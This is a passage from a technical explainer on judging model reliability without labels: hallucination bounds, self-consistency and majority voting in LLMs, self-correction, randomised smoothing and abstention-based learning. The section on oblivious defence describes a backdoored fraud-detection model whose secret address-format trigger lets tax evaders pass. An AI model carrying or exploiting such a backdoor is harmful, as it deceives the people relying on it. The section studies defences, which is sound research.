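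Under these two assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the missing mass, with an error term of order Kn/|U| for a corpus of n documents. *Innovation* points out that the bound is uninformative once n exceeds |U|/K − 1. In the birthday example, |U|/K is at most 365, so the bound is uninformative for any corpus of more than 364 documents. Under the further assumption, roughly, that all unseen statements are equally likely to appear in new text, the error term no longer depends on n and is of order K/|U|, or about 0.3% for birthdays.

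Under the theorem, a model could still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about everyone absent from its training data. It would no longer be calibrated in the theorem's sense, because real documents contain birthdays where the model's answers would not. But it could still be calibrated in the usual sense, by giving any guessed date a confidence of 1/365.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends this work's argument to models that answer questions and may abstain. It attributes hallucination partly to tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, guessing a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%, and guessing a birthday loses almost nine points on average. A model can apply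 this threshold only if its confidence is low on the questions it would get wrong.

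## Agreement and self-consistency: what several matching answers show

A user who has no labelled examples and does not trust a predictor's confidence score can ask several predictors the same question, or ask one language model several times, and check whether the answers match. Researchers call agreement among one model's answers self-consistency. Developers use agreement to choose an answer by majority vote, to decide which answers need no human review, and to grade other models' work. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but they can also match and all be wrong.

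### What disagreement proves

As in the proof of the domain-adaptation bound, two predictors h and h′ can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong. If dis(h, h′) is the share of inputs on which they differ, then

err(h) + err(h′) ≥ dis(h, h′).

If two models differ on 30% of inputs, at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more. This bound requires no labels and holds under any test distribution. It also extends to larger groups, because only one set of matching answers can be right. If ten answers to a question split six, three and one, at least four of them are wrong.

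Agreement gives no upper bound on error, because the predictors may make the same mistakes. If two predictors each have error rate ε, their disagreement rate can range from 0, when their mistakes are identical, to 2ε, when they never err on the same input. In the two-function argument, a hundred learners trained on the same data may all answer 0 at 1.5, and they are just as likely to do so if the right answer is 1. DIS2 derives an upper bound from disagreement, but only with an unproven assumption about the target.

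### The arithmetic of voting

Majority voting works well when the voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose eleven voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability 40%. The majority is wrong if six or more of them are, which has probability

sum of C(11, k) · 0.4^k · 0.6^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11 ≈ 25%,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of eleven. With 101 voters, the probability falls to 2%. But if all the voters make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 40% of the time, however many voters there are.

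Repeated samples from one language model can fail to help even when they are independent. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely, with the probability rising from 75% for 11 samples to 98% for 101. The table shows three models that are all wrong 40% of the time on average but have different error rates on individual questions.

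| Chance of a wrong answer | One sample | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on every question | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 20% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 40% | 38% | 49% |
| 0% on six questions in ten, 100% on the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |

For the second model, voting raises accuracy slightly at first and then lowers it, as the majority settles on the wrong answer to half the questions.

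Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such fixed preferences explain real models' wrong majorities. For each question, they estimated how often a model gives each answer, simulated independent samples from those frequencies, and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in other runs. In five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition maths. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, and differences between their runs could account for the remaining agreement.

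### Estimating error from disagreement

Disagreement can lie anywhere between 0 and 2ε, but for neural networks it is often close to ε. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed this in 2020 for pairs of networks trained on separate datasets. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one experiment with 10,000 training photographs, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average test error of 33.7%, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7% of the test photographs. A developer could therefore estimate the error from the disagreement rate, without test labels.

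Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble is the set of networks that the training procedure can produce, and its confidence in a label is the share of them that choose it.

Suppose that for each photograph in a group, 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the photographs show cats. A random network is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. For any share q, the disagreement and error rates are both 2q(1 − q), so they also match when all the groups are combined.

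The networks must be calibrated on the inputs being tested. If only half the photographs in this group showed cats, the error rate would be 50%, but the networks would still disagree on 32%. If every network gave the same wrong answer on every photograph, the disagreement would be zero and the error 100%. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between disagreement and error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over all labels. They acknowledged that checking this calibration takes labelled test data, which the method is meant to avoid needing.

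Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, called the approach circular. The average disagreement is the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself, so using it to estimate the actual error assumes that the ensemble's confidence is right. They also found that ensembles are less calibrated on inputs where their members disagree more, even without a distribution shift, so the estimate is least reliable on the inputs where a warning would be most useful.

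The equality between disagreement and error sometimes holds after a shift. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks already trained on a large image collection, disagreement was close to error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-50 were wrong on about 74% of the ObjectNet images but disagreed on only 51%.

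A later method compares how often pairs of models agree on familiar and on unfamiliar data, and assumes that accuracy changes in the same way as agreement. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and nine others on 29 unfamiliar datasets. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy across many models. This correlation is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order.

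| Unfamiliar test data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage | 0.991 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.508 |
| Blond men, after training mostly on blond women | 0.162 |
| One demographic group in chest X-rays | −0.530 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | −0.637 |

The agreement method achieved a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method in the comparison. But on the last two datasets in the table, the models it ranked highest tended to be the least accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that failures on subgroups, such as blond men, may come from overconfidence. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently labels blond men "not blond", and other networks trained on the same pictures are likely to do the same.

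### Agreement and accuracy in GPT-4.1

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined self-consistency on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a set of competition maths problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so the relation was real but weak. The table gives the GPQA results, with the third row showing those for a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step.

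| Model | Majority right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Its majority answers were right 48% of the time overall and only 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. When fewer agreed, they were right about 35% of the time.

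Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of the questions. A model biased toward certain positions can choose the same letter in nearly every sample, yet give a different answer to the scientific question when the options are reordered. The fall in accuracy is uncertain because there were so few questions.

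The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini (average agreement of 89% versus 82%), and both had a majority accuracy of 48%. Some GPQA questions may have the wrong official answer, which would make the models look worse than they are. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and Ding's main experiment did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% error rate may not apply to them.

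### Errors repeated in every sample

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models grew. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families of 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much less common in the larger models, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

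Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A score of 50% is chance, and 100% means that the method ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A method that measures how much the meaning varies between samples scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones. These low scores largely follow from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. But methods that don't compare samples also did worse on them. Token probabilities, for example, scored 65% to 86% on errors that varied and 46% to 63% on self-consistent ones.

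The best results came from small classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a model's internal state. When trained and tested on the same kind of question, these scored 75% to 86% on self-consistent errors. Adding a second classifier, which reads the internal state of a different model as it processes the same answer, raised the scores to between 81% and 93%. A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error in every sample on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

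### Switching reasoning on

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They also differ from other models in size and training, which makes the effect of reasoning on agreement hard to isolate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

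The main measure was the probability that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same question are identical. If a model gives five wrong answers to a question and four of them match, the probability is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 60%. Switching reasoning on raised the average probability for both models on all five question sets. For example, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one set of maths problems, and from 65% to 77% on GPQA.

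The two modes fail on different questions, which could have distorted the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated it using only questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The probability rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of questions that models got wrong in more than half their samples fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Voting is most likely to fail on these questions. Bahuguna (2026), whom Althoubi cites, found that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. When a model with reasoning on still gets most samples wrong, its wrong answers are more likely to agree.

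Althoubi found no clear overall loss from the greater agreement. On the maths problems used as the main test, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for reasoning models and for others. When only a minority of samples were right, the most common answer was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. Giving more weight to confident answers was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, question set and model.

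Althoubi warns that the ten comparisons are not fully independent, and that several would be inconclusive alone. The controlled comparison covers two models from one family, with eight samples per question. Agreement also remained a fairly good signal in these models. With reasoning on, it scored 92% to 94% on the main maths problems and 81% to 83% on the other question sets, using the same measure as Tan and colleagues. With reasoning off, the scores were a few points higher.

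### Different models with the same mistakes

Different models learn from overlapping data and can acquire the same misconceptions, so their answers aren't independent like the votes in the arithmetic above. Kim et al., cited by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Chance would have produced about 5 matches, given how often each model chose each option. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the number of matches was not significantly above chance. All four models were wrong on 6 questions, though mistakes in the official answers could explain some of these.

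These results are compatible with the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because Tan's team tested older models on different questions and counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. They varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The table groups the 23,170 results by a consistency score from 0 to 1.

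| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The error rate was almost six times as high among inconsistent answers as among consistent ones. But consistent answers were so much more common that they still accounted for 60% of all errors. A developer who accepted only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would not help much, because in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

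The two models often failed on the same questions. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 questions and variants that both had answered. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of these both were also highly consistent. Some of the excess must arise because some questions are harder than others, but whatever the cause, shared failures make voting less effective than it would be if the mistakes were independent.

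The "judges" in the paper's title are models that grade answers, but the experiment tests models that answer questions. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova cite a study by Krumdick et al. that did test models that grade answers. Without a reference answer, these judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions they could answer correctly themselves. A panel of judges can therefore unanimously approve a wrong answer if they all share the mistake behind it.

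### Agreement on unfamiliar problems

Training can weaken or even reverse the link between agreement and accuracy. In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, Jukić and Titov (2026) studied a method that trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see a worked solution. The standard version raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.4% to 84.1% on maths problems like those in training, but lowered its average accuracy from 51.9% to 43.8% on four other collections of maths problems.

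Jukić and Titov then drew 16 solutions to each problem from the other collections and compared agreement with the accuracy of the majority answer. Among problems with more than 60% agreement, accuracy after standard training fell from 53% to 43% as agreement increased. A user who accepted only the answers with the highest agreement would have been wrong more often than one who accepted those with moderate agreement.

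They attribute the problem to a teacher that knows the solution and is therefore confident about steps the model could not have worked out. Imitating this confidence leaves the model with fewer alternatives to explore. Their version limits the teacher's influence where the model gives the teacher's preferred steps a low probability, and limits how far the model's predictions can move during training. With this version, majority accuracy rose with agreement, from 60% to 89%, and average accuracy on the other collections was 60.5%. The distribution shift was fairly mild, since all the collections contain competition maths and differ mainly in source and difficulty.

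### Where agreement is still useful

Ding tested a rule that stops drawing samples once enough of them agree. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. The rule works even when the majority is wrong, because it only has to predict the majority answer among all 50 samples. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model was less successful. The best version got 36% of the questions right, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini, because GPT-4.1 was no better at the hard questions.

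Disagreement between answers helps reviewers decide what to check first. In the finance experiment, they would have found 40% of the errors by reading only the inconsistent answers, about a tenth of the results. A second model can reveal more errors if its mistakes differ from those of the first, and Tan and colleagues got the largest improvement from a larger model of a different family. To estimate how many errors remain among the answers that agree, a developer needs a labelled sample of the inputs the model receives in use, as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend.

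Comparing answers to different questions can reveal more than repeating one question, if a known algebraic rule connects the right answers.

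## Randomised queries: self-correction and smoothing

Someone whose calculator always gets 7 × 13 wrong can still find the answer by using it to compute 7 × 63 and 7 × 50, then subtracting the second from the first, if it gets both of those right. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, developed this idea into self-correction, which uses a program that is right on most inputs to find the right answer on any input with high probability.

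### Correcting a linear function

The method works on a finite group, which here means a finite set of inputs whose sums and differences are also in the set. An example is the integers from 0 to 99 with arithmetic modulo 100, where 99 + 1 = 0. A function f on the group is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, as with f(x) = 7x modulo 100.

Suppose a program P computes f correctly on 95% of the inputs. To find f(x):

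1. Pick r at random from the whole group.
2. Run P on x + r and on r.
3. Return P(x + r) − P(r).

If both of P's answers are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). For x = 13 and r = 50, this gives 41 − 50 = −9, which is 91 modulo 100, or 7 × 13.

The input r is random, so P gets it wrong with probability 5%. The input x + r is also random, because each element of the group equals x + r for exactly one r, so P gets it wrong with probability 5% too. The two inputs are related, but the chance that at least one answer is wrong is still at most 10%. The difference between the two answers is therefore right at least 90% of the time for every x, including those on which P always fails. A majority vote over 11 independent choices of r is wrong with probability at most 0.03%, and one over 21 choices with probability below one in 700,000.

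The probability in this guarantee is over the algorithm's random choices, as it was for the program that sampled digits from a list. Each query by itself is a typical input, even when x is not. But P must be right on most of the group. If it is right on only 70% of inputs, the difference may be right only 40% of the time, and a majority vote may make the answer even less likely to be right.

A random self-reduction is any procedure that computes f(x) from the values of f at random inputs, each of which is uniformly distributed when considered alone. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, trace the idea to work on cryptography by Goldwasser and Micali in 1984. For quadratic functions modulo a prime larger than 3, one such reduction is

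f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

With three queries, each wrong 5% of the time, the result is right at least 85% of the time. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 queries, so at degree 9 the bound on the error reaches 50%, and a majority vote is no longer guaranteed to be right unless P is more accurate. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) lists other functions with self-correctors, including integer multiplication and matrix multiplication over a finite field.

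### The linearity test

The user also needs to know that P is right on most inputs. The linearity test picks x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), which doesn't require any correct answers. MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* prove that if the test fails on a share δ of all pairs, with δ below 1/16, then P agrees with some linear function on at least a share 1 − 2δ of inputs. If 120 random pairs all pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that δ is below 2.5%, and therefore that P agrees with a linear function on at least 95% of inputs.

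At higher failure rates, P can be far from linear. In an example by Coppersmith, P(x) is 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively, on division by 3. The test fails only if x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2, which happens for 2/9 of the pairs. Yet the closest linear function, which is always 0, differs from P on two thirds of the inputs.

Passing the test does not show that P is close to the target. A program that computes 2f also passes, because 2f(x) + 2f(y) = 2f(x + y). If f(x) is 7x modulo 100, then 2f(x) is 14x, which is wrong on every input except 0. Self-correction would return the same wrong answers, because all 11 trials would produce them.

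Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore added a second test, which Warmbrand calls the neighbour test. In this example, it checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7 for random z. The program 2f fails every time, because its answers go up by 14. The test requires one labelled example, f(1) = 7. If the inputs are strings of d binary digits, determining a linear function takes d labelled examples, one for each digit.

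### A known identity

Self-correction depends on an identity that links the answer on an unusual input to answers on typical ones. Random guessing cannot decide between f₀ and f₁ at 1.5. If f were known to be linear, f(1.5) would have to equal f(0.8) + f(0.7), which is 0 under both functions, and this would rule out f₁. The identity therefore determines the answer, while the random choice of queries only protects against scattered mistakes in P.

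Most prediction tasks have no such identity. Adding a random image to a lung scan doesn't produce another lung scan, and no known formula gives the diagnosis for one patient from the diagnoses for two others.

An identity is also not enough if it relates an unfamiliar input only to other unfamiliar inputs. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question, for example, doesn't change which option is right. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, notes that shuffling somewhat resembles self-correction. It can reveal a preference for certain positions, as in Ding's experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, but the answer to every shuffled version depends on the same unfamiliar fact.

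Erata and colleagues wrote software that searches for identities. It runs a program on related random inputs, such as x, r and x + r, fits formulas to the results and tries to verify those formulas. With a language model proposing which inputs to combine, it found random self-reductions for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. One was for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a score into a probability. The odds at x equal the odds at x + r divided by the odds at r. If σ(x + r) is 90% and σ(r) is 75%, the odds are 9 and 3, so the odds at x are 9/3 = 3 and σ(x) is 75%.

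These functions all have known formulas, so the software could check its proposals against them. When a target is known only through labelled examples, applying an identity that fits the training data to inputs outside the data's support requires another assumption.

### Removing backdoors from a learned model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applied self-correction to models with backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let a developer control a model's answers on chosen inputs. For example, a tax authority buys a model that detects fraudulent filings, and its developer secretly sells tax evaders a way past it. A small change, such as writing "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street", makes the model approve the filing. Earlier work had shown that detecting some backdoors would require breaking standard encryption. Self-correction doesn't have to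 detect them, because a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect random queries.

Suppose the labels are close to a linear function of n features, and the inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region. The simple method fails because x − r may lie outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x, each of which is by itself evenly distributed over the region. They run the model on both points and extend the line through the two answers to estimate the label at x. They repeat this several times and take the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labelled examples beyond those used to check the model's average accuracy.

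Extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of order n. In a 100-dimensional ball, random points lie on average 99% of the way from the centre to the surface. If x is at the centre, the two points are each about 0.99 radii from x but only about 0.01 radii apart, so the line must extend about 100 times the distance between them. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit at every x, the theorem requires the model to be within 0.0005 units on most inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the factor grows to order (nd²)^d, or about 160,000 for quadratics with 100 features, ignoring constants.

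Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the corrected answer at every x is close to the value of a fixed function that the developer cannot influence. This function is accurate on average, but they do not claim it gives the true label at each x. If an unusual but honest tax filing doesn't follow the linear pattern, the corrected answer can still be wrong.

### Evaluating a model on questions it has seen

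Talwar uses self-correction to evaluate a model that may have seen the test questions during training. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 100 binary digits, and the target is a parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of the digits in certain positions are 1. A model could memorise the right answers to 1,000 test questions and use a different parity function for everything else. It would score 100% on the test and about 50% in use, since two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings.

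An evaluator can reveal the problem by self-correcting the model's answers to the test questions. The random queries almost never hit a memorised string, so the corrected answers follow the wrong parity function and disagree with about half of the labels. The evaluator can then use fresh unlabelled inputs to estimate how often the model differs from its corrected version. Checking only that the model is close to some parity function would not reveal the problem, for the same reason that 2f passes the linearity test.

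Talwar proves that the evaluator still needs enough labelled examples to determine the target within the hypothesis class, which generally means at least as many as the class's VC dimension. For parity functions on d digits, this is of order d. The method also requires a self-corrector for the class and a suitable input distribution. A distribution is suitable for parity functions if the digits are independent and each is 1 with probability between 10% and 90%. The method estimates average performance on that distribution and doesn't cover a shift to another.

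### Answers that come with a proof

Another approach is to make the model prove each answer to a verifier, a separate program that may ask it random questions. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random list v of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Bv) = Cv, which is much faster than computing AB. A wrong C passes each check with probability at most 1/2, so it passes 20 independent checks with probability below one in a million. This holds for every A and B, however unusual, and for every way of producing C.

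Amit and colleagues use the term "self-proving models" for models trained to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier must reject false claims from every possible prover, but the model's success at proving true claims is measured only on average over inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, such a model may fail to prove its answer, but the verifier will rarely accept a wrong one.

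Someone must first write a verifier for the task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies trained verifiers instead. A trained verifier is another predictor, so it can also make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Some proofs about models don't establish that the output is correct. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that research on verifiable machine learning has mostly focused on proving that a computation was carried out as claimed. A hospital could use such a proof to confirm that a company ran the agreed network on a scan, but the network's diagnosis could still be wrong.

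### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't need an identity, but it guarantees less. It protects image classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but change the classifier's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

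Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A standard normal variable is below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

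The proof is based on the network whose vote is easiest to overturn. With two classes, this network divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, so only the noise in the direction of the change affects the vote. In the example, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original image for 90% of the noisy copies to fall on one side. Moving the image 0.3 towards the boundary lowers that share to 75%, and moving it 0.64 lowers it to 50%. No other network with the same vote on the original image can lose its majority under a smaller change. The formula therefore holds for every network, and no larger radius can be guaranteed without further information about the network.

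In practice, p_A has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. If 100 copies all give the same answer, the largest certifiable radius with 99.9% confidence at σ = 0.5 is about 0.75, and with 100,000 copies it is about 1.9. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs. An answer counts as certified only if it is correct and its certified radius is at least the one shown. For each radius, Cohen and colleagues chose the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy.

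| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. These original results don't indicate what current networks can achieve. More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Noisy photographs are also out-of-distribution inputs for a normally trained network, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies of photographs.

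The certificate guarantees only that the answer does not change nearby, and that answer can be wrong. A network that outputs "normal" for every possible image has p_A = 100%, so the formula gives it an infinite radius everywhere, including around the COVID scans. Certified accuracy can count correct answers only because the test photographs have labels. Extending that correctness to the images around a correctly classified photograph requires assuming that the true label doesn't change within the radius, which is the assumption of a gap between classes discussed earlier.

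The certificate also covers only inputs within a radius of 0.64, which is a short distance. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values between 0 and 1. Changing each value by 0.1 moves the photograph a distance of about 39, roughly 60 times the radius.

Goldwasser and colleagues explain that smoothing also doesn't protect against backdoors. Its random queries all lie near x, so a developer can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood while hardly changing its average accuracy.

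## Abstaining when the remaining hypotheses disagree

When the target must be either f₀ or f₁, a learner cannot determine from the training data which is right at 1.5, but it can detect that they disagree there and request the label. That one label identifies the target and so determines its value at every input. The same method works for any finite list of candidate functions, provided the target is on the list.

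### The rule and its proof

The learner starts with N hypotheses and treats each new input as follows.

1. Compute the answer that each remaining hypothesis gives.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise abstain, ask for the label, and delete every hypothesis that gave a different answer.

Assume the labels contain no noise and the target is one of the N hypotheses. The target matches every label, so the learner never deletes it. Whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree, the target is among them, so the answer is right. After each abstention, the learner deletes at least one hypothesis, because two of them disagreed and at most one of those can match the label. After N − 1 deletions only the target is left, so the learner abstains at most N − 1 times.

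This guarantee is worst-case, so it covers inputs outside the support of P and inputs that an opponent chooses. But it requires the target to be on the list of hypotheses, and training data cannot confirm that it is. If the target is missing, the remaining hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer, as repeated samples from one language model can. The learner finds out only if a label contradicts every remaining hypothesis.

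Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights from the list of people in the bar. With 20 patrons, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times, although more than a million groups could turn up.

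### Learners that know what they know

Li and colleagues use the name KWIK ("knows what it knows") for learning that combines these two guarantees. An adversary picks a target from the hypothesis class and then picks the inputs one at a time. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", and in the second case it sees the label, possibly with noise. A KWIK learner must meet two conditions:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives during the whole run is within ε of the truth.
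- It says "I don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times, where B ideally grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters of the class.

PAC learning assumes a fixed distribution P. This assumption is unrealistic for a program whose actions affect what it sees next, such as a robot exploring a building. KWIK learning does not make this assumption.

Linear functions are easy to learn in this sense, even though there are infinitely many of them. If f(1, 1) = 5, then f(100, 100) must be 500, so the learner can give that answer after one example. It abstains only when an input is linearly independent of those in its earlier examples, which happens at most d times with d variables. With noisy labels, the known bound is of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. Even learning a coin's probability of heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% probability, can take 738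 tosses under the bound that Li and colleagues use.

Arbital describes a system that predicts people's answers to yes-or-no questions by consulting 100 experts, one of whom is good. If the experts who have done well so far all give probabilities within ε of each other, the system outputs one of those probabilities. Otherwise it asks the person and rewards or penalises each expert according to the answer. If the experts gave definite answers and one was always right, 99 questions would be enough. When they give probabilities, the system needs to ask more questions, because a single answer rarely proves an expert wrong. Arbital adds that it is hard to prove KWIK guarantees for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

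### Simple classes that defeat the rule

Suppose the hypotheses are all the rules that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, and the first million labels are all 0. Any new input lies in some very short interval that contains none of the earlier inputs, so the remaining hypotheses disagree on it and the learner must abstain. An adversary who never repeats an input and stays outside the true interval can make the learner abstain in every round, even though intervals have a VC dimension of only 2.

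Allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often it must abstain. One example is learning a rule of the form "yes if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present", with n features to choose from. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions, ignoring constants.

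Random inputs reduce the number of abstentions in some classes. With threshold rules, the remaining hypotheses disagree only between the largest input labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0. After n random examples, a new one falls in this gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1). Over a million rounds, the expected number of abstentions is therefore at most about 28.

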